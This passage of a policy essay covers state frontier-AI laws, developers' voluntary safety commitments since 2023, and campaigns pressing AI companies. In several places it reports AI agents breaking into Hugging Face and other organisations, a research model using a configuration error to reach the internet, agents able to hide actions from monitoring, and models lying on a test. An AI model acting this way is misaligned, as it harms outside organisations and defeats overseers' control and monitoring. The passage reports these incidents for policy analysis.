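| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | A few duties start in January 2027, audits and most others in January 2028 |
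| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Standards for organisations that assess AI, and a state register of auditors | SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers published these frameworks voluntarily before any state required them to. Illinois places its heaviest duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

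WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York required only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. Illinois will require one every year. But according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass by following it.

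California's September laws require less than Illinois's. The office of SB 813's sponsor calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets independence rules for auditors who register with the state, according to CIO Dive. Together, the two laws could create the auditing profession that a later audit requirement would need.

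### Whether the first AI laws eased the later ones

Illinois borrowed much of its law from California, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. OpenAI said the three states were starting to create "a de facto national framework". Developers that already had to publish a framework in California would pay little extra to publish the same one in Illinois, which probably reduced their resistance. The trade group TechNet objected to the new audit requirement, arguing that it would force private auditors to make highly subjective judgements.

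In Pahle and colleagues' terms, this is more "ratcheting out" than ratcheting up. The same disclosure rules have spread to more places, and only the annual audit is clearly stricter.

Other explanations for the audits are plausible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes Anthropic arguing for third-party testing in March 2024, well before SB 53. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation", including powers to block unsafe models. He said the risks had become real, and did not credit transparency laws with changing his mind. The Illinois bill's House sponsor pointed to Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release to the public. More capable AI might have led to stricter laws even if California had never passed SB 53.

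Not every state has followed. Utah's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California does. The White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor plans to bring it back, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

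Lawmakers can use disclosure to retreat from a stricter rule as well as to move towards one. Colorado's 2024 law regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, but in May 2026 the state replaced it with one based mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

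Congress could also halt the sequence. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, and as of the end of November 2026 no federal statute overrode those laws. But the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The failed American bill on hens' cages contained a similar clause.

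Lori Trahan, the Democrat among the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, now wants the act to override only weaker state laws. She is also adding disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of her version, but President Trump could still veto it. For states that want to move from disclosure to limits, the wording of the override clause may matter more than anything in their own laws.

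### What made a limit possible

A report helps officials set a limit only if it contains a figure they can compare across companies and check. New York building owners reported their energy use, which the city could convert into tons of carbon, the unit it later capped. Food companies reported grams of trans fat, and the FDA then nearly eliminated its main source. The toxic-release figures could also be compared across companies but were harder to check. In Congo, companies could not reliably measure how much money reached armed groups.

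Safety frameworks contain no such figure. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds for danger, so officials cannot rank developers as New York ranks buildings. Illinois's audits will make the reports more reliable but not comparable. California's standards for assessing AI could help make them comparable if developers choose to use them.

Whether disclosure leads to a limit also depends on how much the limit would cost companies. Most New York owners could meet the first cap without major work, and food companies found substitutes for trans fat. An AI developer that has to hold back a dangerous model may have no substitute to sell, and its rivals can release theirs. Disclosure does little to reduce that cost, so better reports alone are unlikely to make developers accept a limit. Developers might object less if the limit bound all their rivals too, but a state can bind only companies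 that serve its residents, and a foreign competitor might not need to serve them.

Finally, somebody must have the power to impose the limit and a reason to do so. New York City could cap its own buildings, and the FDA could ban an ingredient. American officials had no comparable control over mines in Congo. The states have some power over frontier AI, because their laws apply to any large developer whose models people there can use.

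Four older cases cannot show how often disclosure leads to limits, especially since two of them are famous because disclosure did lead to limits. But they suggest how to write a disclosure rule that makes a limit easier to win later. Lawmakers could require every frontier developer to run the same tests and publish the results. They could also treat a missing result as a reason to delay a model's release, though developers would probably resist this much more than the testing requirement, because it would already be a limit.

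## What frontier AI developers have promised since 2023

AI developers have made various voluntary promises since 2023, including safety frameworks. Most commit a company to test, report or consult, and only a few have ever committed a company to stop.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, lists the commitments. The companies agreed to search their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who found flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They also agreed to protect the *weights* of unreleased models.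 Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The last two commitments covered research into AI's harms and benefits.

The White House wanted companies to make sure their products were safe before release, but the commitments prohibited almost nothing in practice and did not specify any test result that would prevent a release.

In September 2023, Anthropic added a limit in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework, which consisted of if-then promises. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. If they were not ready, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

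Like campaigners, Anthropic hoped this first step would lead to others. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had expected the policy to make its own teams build safeguards in time, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and eventually inform laws. It had also recognised that it probably could not meet the requirements for the most dangerous models alone. It left those requirements largely undefined and hoped governments would be helping by the time it had to meet them. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

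In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. On paper, the series of promises was strictest at this point, because most of the leading developers had now promised to stop if they could not meet their thresholds.

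### Looser frameworks in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but weakened some details. Anthropic previously had to introduce stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but under the revision it only had to run more tests and speed up its preparations. The revision also doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

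Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists these changes and the reasons for them. The company had concluded that models able to copy themselves at the level it first had in mind did not need the stricter safeguards, and it found that the three-month schedule made teams focus on testing frequently. The 2024 revision also added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, so it was not simply a retreat.

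Two changes in 2025 clearly weakened earlier commitments. In April, OpenAI gave itself the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In May, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its next security level had to prevent from stealing model weights, days before it first applied that level to a model.

That level, ASL-3, is still the best example of an early promise leading to costly action. Anthropic says it developed better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons to comply with its own policy. It found that it could meet the whole standard alone at reasonable cost.

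### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the promise to pause with narrower ones. They apply to what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic will now delay such a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
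- **Every competitor at that level has strong safety measures.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic has not promised to delay if one careless rival is close behind. It considers this situation likely and argues that pausing then could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The new version also added reporting duties. Anthropic must publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months and, in some cases, have outsiders review it. It must commission a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures, and publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

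Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Second, the American government had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. Here Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently secure model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

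Critics replied that the promise was valuable only if it held under competition. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. One person responded that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its promise. He asked why any other developer should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

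The critics are right that competition was a weak excuse, since Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals and that it might not manage the later safeguards alone. But its argument about acting alone is serious. The restaurants that left the Better Chicken Commitment similarly said they had signed expecting the whole market to change. Like them, Anthropic kept the part of its promise that it could manage and dropped the part that had become difficult. It gave up almost nothing by promising to pause in 2023, when no model was near the thresholds.

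### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers searched each company's published material up to the end of 2024 and scored it separately. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

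OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83.3 per cent). Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 76.7 and Apple 13.3. The average was about 54 per cent.

Companies scored highest on the promises that suited them commercially. All of them described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Some high scores mean little, because many of the 14 companies that got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound had no models that make either.

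Security of model weights was the weakest area, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 per cent, but its results section gives 22.9 per cent. None of the other five companies scored above two-thirds, so the average cannot be higher than 21 per cent, and the lower figure is more plausible.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The scores therefore measure how much evidence a company had offered. This is a fair test of accountability, but it does not reliably show how the company behaved.

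We also cannot tell from these scores whether the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. But the leading developers may already have been doing most of what they committed to. It is hard to attribute a company's second concession to its first for the same reason.

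More recent assessments have relied on companies' private data, but each covers a single company. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

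Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company met a goal to find weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters at least as well as hundreds of outside testers had. This suggests that a company can take a non-binding goal seriously, though Anthropic both set this one and judged whether it had succeeded.

### Break-ins and pauses at OpenAI

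In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests.

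OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the second pause lasted no more than 11 days.

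OpenAI also held back a finished product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had set, according to Reuters.

On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more lasting rule. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, ideally with a *safety case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

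By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools.

These are stricter than OpenAI's earlier practices, and the ban on internet access is an actual limit. But OpenAI still decides whether its own evidence is good enough. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

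### Inviting outsiders in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since around the summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. He promised that Anthropic would host *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made the same promise that day.

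Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It commits the companies to outside checks but does not bar them from training or releasing anything.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received offices, company computers and access to internal systems, and they may publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models work.

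Anthropic's other main evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it may be less willing than a non-profit to publish damaging findings. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or settled who should pay for them.

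OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the scheme as a pilot. Apollo will place a team of six at the company for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

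In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He noticed that OpenAI cited its obligations under the Accord but not Altman's pledge. If he is right, the Accord gave OpenAI a weaker standard to point to, as the Sustainable Chicken Forum did for restaurants. However, signing the Accord may also have led OpenAI to invite assessors in sooner.

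Even good access has limits. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared private data and let METR interview its researchers. This project was separate from the embedded scheme and began before it. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. His reasoning is plausible, but outsiders who read METR's conclusions still have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

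### Anthropic crosses a threshold and then delays

METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9 estimate.

Five days later, in documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest public model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

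The original 2023 policy required a company to pause if it crossed a threshold without the right safeguards. Under the February 2026 terms, crossing this particular threshold mainly leads to outside review and to work on security and monitoring. It requires a delay only if Anthropic is well ahead or if its rivals are all careful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also revised the threshold by August. That revision makes it harder to compare the November announcement with the earlier promise.

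Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other steps as voluntary first moves towards the laws he wants. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

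Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead. But the delay is much less substantial in absolute terms. If Anthropic did nothing for six weeks and worked at 1.9 times its old speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in about 87 weeks. In fact, it is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay.

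On a second measure, Anthropic will do less alone than it wants the law to require of everyone. Amodei proposed that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after it first sold shares to the public, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This does not prove that the delay raised the price, because the same essay described how Claude was speeding up Anthropic's own software development, and investors sold shares in several software companies that day. But it is a reason to doubt that a developer's share price will always fall when it slows down.

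### More procedure and fewer fixed limits

The published promises have become weaker since 2024 in what they forbid, even though companies behaved more cautiously in late 2026:

| Step | Effect on what companies forbid themselves | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Almost none | Government |
| Anthropic's first framework, September 2023 | Stronger | Anthropic's own initiative |
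| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Stronger | Governments, building on the first frameworks |
| Framework revisions, October 2024 to May 2025 | Mostly weaker | Rivals and practical difficulties |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Weaker on pausing | Rivals and the lack of federal law |
| OpenAI's pauses and new training rules, August to November 2026 | Stronger | Incidents |
| White House Accord and embedded evaluators, September to November 2026 | Unchanged, with more outside checks | Incidents, government and rivals |
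| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Stronger for now, with no new lasting limit | Unclear |

Companies have mostly added procedures since 2023, and have not given up more with each new promise in the way campaigners hope for. They now test, document and explain far more than they did then, but the clearest promise to stop has gone. Their most expensive decisions in 2026 were also temporary. OpenAI resumed training when it judged that its defences were ready, and Anthropic will make the same judgement in January.

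Incidents best explain the changes at OpenAI. The company says the Hugging Face attack showed it could not rely on sealed environments alone. The cause of Anthropic's delay is harder to identify. Amodei denied that any incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the delay, but he announced it after months of public alarm about escaping agents and less than four weeks after METR's report.

Earlier promises probably helped in less visible ways. Anthropic's policy led it to build filters and test for dangerous abilities, and a company without that experience would find it harder to know when to slow down. Committees and reports may have had a similar effect on the companies McDonnell and colleagues studied. But nobody can say whether Anthropic would have delayed its model in 2026 without its 2023 policy.

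Rivals copied Anthropic's framework, and Altman matched its offer on evaluators within a day, but Anthropic blamed competition when it abandoned its promise to pause. Recruitment may be one reason that companies copy each other. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this story. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job.

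California law now requires large developers that serve the state to publish a framework, which makes that promise hard to withdraw. But the law may also have encouraged Anthropic to promise less in the document it covers. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a separate compliance framework rather than in the RSP. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin calls that framework weaker and says it contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. If he is right, the law makes companies keep their own promises but leaves out what may be the most important models, the unreleased ones that Anthropic uses to build their successors.

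## Campaigns aimed at AI developers so far

Governments, rivals and accidents explain most of what AI developers have conceded since 2023, but a few campaigners have also tried to influence them directly. Harris had proposed that campaigners copy the animal-welfare movement, and Tyler Johnston, who had campaigned for cage-free eggs, soon did so. In June 2024 he announced The Midas Project, a non-profit that puts public pressure on AI companies.

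Johnston thought regulation was the best answer to the risks of AI but was coming too slowly. He wrote that most activists either dismissed companies' voluntary policies as a sham or demanded a worldwide halt. He planned to single out the least responsible companies and ask them to catch up with the rest of the industry.

### Starting with a small company

The Midas Project's first big campaign was against Cognition, a start-up that sells Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code on its own. The group asked Cognition to publish a policy on testing for dangers, as most leading developers had already done. Cognition had not answered the group's emails. Supporters signed a petition, posted on Twitter, and emailed and called people with influence over the company.

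Johnston chose Cognition partly because it was small. Animal groups had begun by persuading local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and later pressed McDonald's over its eggs. He wanted to build a reputation in the same way before campaigning against the largest companies, but hoped to "scale quickly" because there was less time with AI. He largely agreed with one reader's objection that a win at Cognition would do little about the most dangerous systems, since the company mostly built on models trained by others.

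The campaign seems to have failed. *Devin*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-based catalogue of AI agents, later listed Cognition's safety policies as "Unknown". That doesn't prove Cognition had none, but publishing a policy achieves little if people who look for it can't find it.

Cognition also didn't stay small, and starting with a small target works only if it is still small when the campaigners are strong enough to beat it. Investors valued Cognition at $2 billion when the campaign began. Two years after Devin's launch, Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reported revenue at a yearly rate of $492 million and customers including Goldman Sachs and the US Army.

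Cognition had made no promise that campaigners could hold it to. They could only point out that other companies had done more.

### Grading companies on their own promises

The Midas Project then turned to the 16 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. These companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, and The Midas Project (2025) graded them nine days after the deadline. Ten had not publicly met every part of the commitment, and six got an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

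Elon Musk's company xAI was among those that fell short. It published a draft safety framework consisting largely of placeholders, set itself a new deadline of 10 May, and missed that too. The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). xAI published a fuller framework in August. The pressure may have helped, though the company had already said it would publish one.

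Brittney Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the less encouraging events that followed. The new framework barred xAI from releasing any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent. The campaigners had got the document they asked for, with a real limit in it, but xAI decided when the limit applied.

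By December 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, up from 16, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted only 12 companies with a published safety policy.

The Midas Project now runs a public dashboard that tracks how companies change or break their policies, and it questions the companies about them. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new safety tests after a material improvement. Google first told the group that the old tests still applied. When asked again, it said it had run more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the group to suspect that the earlier update had already given users a new model.

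The group's demands have grown since 2024. It first asked a company to write a policy, then asked companies to keep the policies they had promised. Gallagher now wants independent experts to write the standards under government oversight, as they do for American accounting rules. Each broken promise gave the group evidence for its next demand. But the latest demand is aimed at lawmakers, because a company that ignores its own rules is unlikely to ask outsiders to write them.

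### Google DeepMind's missing report

PauseAI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, made the clearest attempt to turn an old promise into a new concession. It asked Google DeepMind for something much more modest than a halt. (Johnston was on PauseAI's board when he launched The Midas Project.)

At the Seoul AI summit, Google promised to assess its models' risks before releasing them and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report, calling the release "experimental". It published a short report on 16 April, and on 28 April added a mention of outside testers without naming them.

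PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* argues that Google broke the spirit of the first promise and the letter of the second. That distinction is fair because Google said it had tested the model before release, and the promises PauseAI quotes set no date for publishing the results. But Google would not tell reporters who asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had been involved.

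PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. It expected more than 100 people and called the event its biggest protest yet. Its volunteers also emailed their MPs, and on 29 August it published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians, a number that has since risen to 63. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) made three demands:

- Google should treat a model as deployed once the public can use it.
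- It should set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models.
- It should say which governments and outside groups test each model, and when.

These go a little further than the Seoul text, so the letter was a small escalation as well as an attempt at enforcement.

A Google spokesperson insisted to Fortune that the company was keeping its promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google conceded part of the third demand when it told TIME that the testers had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the AI Security Institute had received the model only after its release.

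Google did better with its next major model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes how outside groups tested an earlier version and how their findings informed Google's decision that the model was safe enough to release. The report refers to those who tested for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers only as "third party evaluator(s)". In December, Google DeepMind (2025) again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its testers. The campaign may have contributed to this improvement, but so may journalists' questions since April and the new Californian and European rules on safety frameworks.

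Nolan notes that Meta's report on its Llama 4 model was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. But Google DeepMind is based in London, where British politicians' disapproval matters most, and it had signed a promise that those politicians could quote.

The promise also limited what campaigners could ask for. They had a strong case about models open to the public, but a weaker one about models that Google uses only internally. Those internal models may be more dangerous because they are newer and fewer outsiders know about them.

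Some activists have demanded far more, without a company promise to point to. In 2025 a handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind's office, after attending a brief PauseAI protest that he thought companies could easily ignore. The strikes got attention, but no company stopped its work. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, says its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

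### Who can put pressure on an AI company

When Johnston announced his plan, one reader doubted that he could threaten Cognition with a large enough loss to make it give in. The reader argued that animal groups had influenced companies that sell to the public, while a coding agent is a product for businesses.

Johnston replied that caterers, who sell to institutions, had been the animal groups' easiest targets. A university that moves its catering contract can cost the caterer millions. He also cited 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. The reader conceded the point, perhaps too quickly. Johnston said that universities care about eggs because their students do. Goldman Sachs's clients, however, have little reason to care which agent its programmers use, unless the agent leaks the clients' data. Business customers are therefore more likely to demand security and reliability,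 which they need anyway, than protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

Business customers may also find it hard to leave. A bank that has built an agent into its software development has to test a replacement and retrain its staff, whereas someone who pays for a chatbot can cancel in minutes. Cognition says Mercedes-Benz used Devin to finish an eight-month project in eight days. A customer who saves that much time is unlikely to leave because the developer lacks a policy that campaigners want.

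Cognition's revenue gives a rough idea of what customers could win. A campaign that drove away 1 per cent of its business would cost the company about $5 million a year, probably more than writing a safety policy and running some tests. Withdrawing Devin for three months would cost it about $123 million in revenue, so campaigners demanding that would have to threaten a quarter of its annual sales.

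Companies like Cognition might be more useful to campaigners as customers than as targets. The AI Agent Index records that Cognition's Devin runs on various models, including one of OpenAI's. A company that can already switch between models can easily move its orders from one developer to another, which gives it leverage similar to Unilever's when it used a large contract to get Wilmar to adopt a stricter palm oil policy. Campaigners could ask such companies to buy only from developers that meet a certain standard. The companies would be hard to persuade if the safest developer's model were noticeably worse.

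The same reader thought AI companies worry less about their public image than about regulation and losing employees to rivals. The point about employees seems right, since few people can build frontier models. Transformer reports that safety researchers inside the leading companies have successfully argued for a significant amount of computing power for their work. This costs the companies money, and it is more than any outside campaign described here has won. But employees often own shares in the company, and one who leaves in protest may end up doing the same work for a competitor. Employees are therefore better placed to win resources for safety than to halt their employer's main project.

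Investors could push for or against safety commitments. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors who fund billion-dollar training runs will not accept safety promises that reduce their returns. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, but that is only weak evidence against this argument.

Politicians, unlike customers, can threaten companies with a law that binds all of them at once. So far the penalties are small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation of its disclosure law, while investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in early 2026. The industry is also putting pressure on politicians. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a network of political groups with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose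 those who don't.

### Punishing the first company to move

Before he founded The Midas Project, Johnston warned in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that it is easy to reward AI companies for looking better instead of being better. His example was a campaign against responsible scaling policies, the if-then promises that Anthropic had introduced. Its advertisements quoted the heads of AI companies admitting that their technology could end in catastrophe. Johnston thought both the admissions and the policies were good, if inadequate. He worried that if campaigners used them against the companies, executives would learn to say less and companies would publish fewer policies. Attention would also shift away from the companies that had said and done nothing.

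One reader defended the advertisements, arguing that if an executive believes there is a 10 per cent chance his product will cause a catastrophe on that scale, the public is entitled to know and to ask why he is building it. Another thought there was almost no risk of executives going quiet, because they would not want to leave the public debate to their rivals.

Campaigners also have broader reasons to press a company that has already made a commitment. It has shown that it cares about its reputation, so it may be the easiest to persuade again, and campaigners can then measure its rivals against it. Greenpeace occupied a Wilmar refinery in September 2018, almost five years after Wilmar had adopted its strict palm oil policy, and that December Wilmar promised to suspend purchases from suppliers that violated the policy. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US objects to treating some AI companies as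 "good guys" because he thinks they are all in the same dangerous race.

Later events seem to strengthen Johnston's warning. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said its promise to pause had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a campaign to hold a company to such a promise would add to that pressure, unless outsiders ran the tests. The xAI model that scored one point under the limit on lying raises a similar suspicion, though there is no evidence that xAI trained it to pass.

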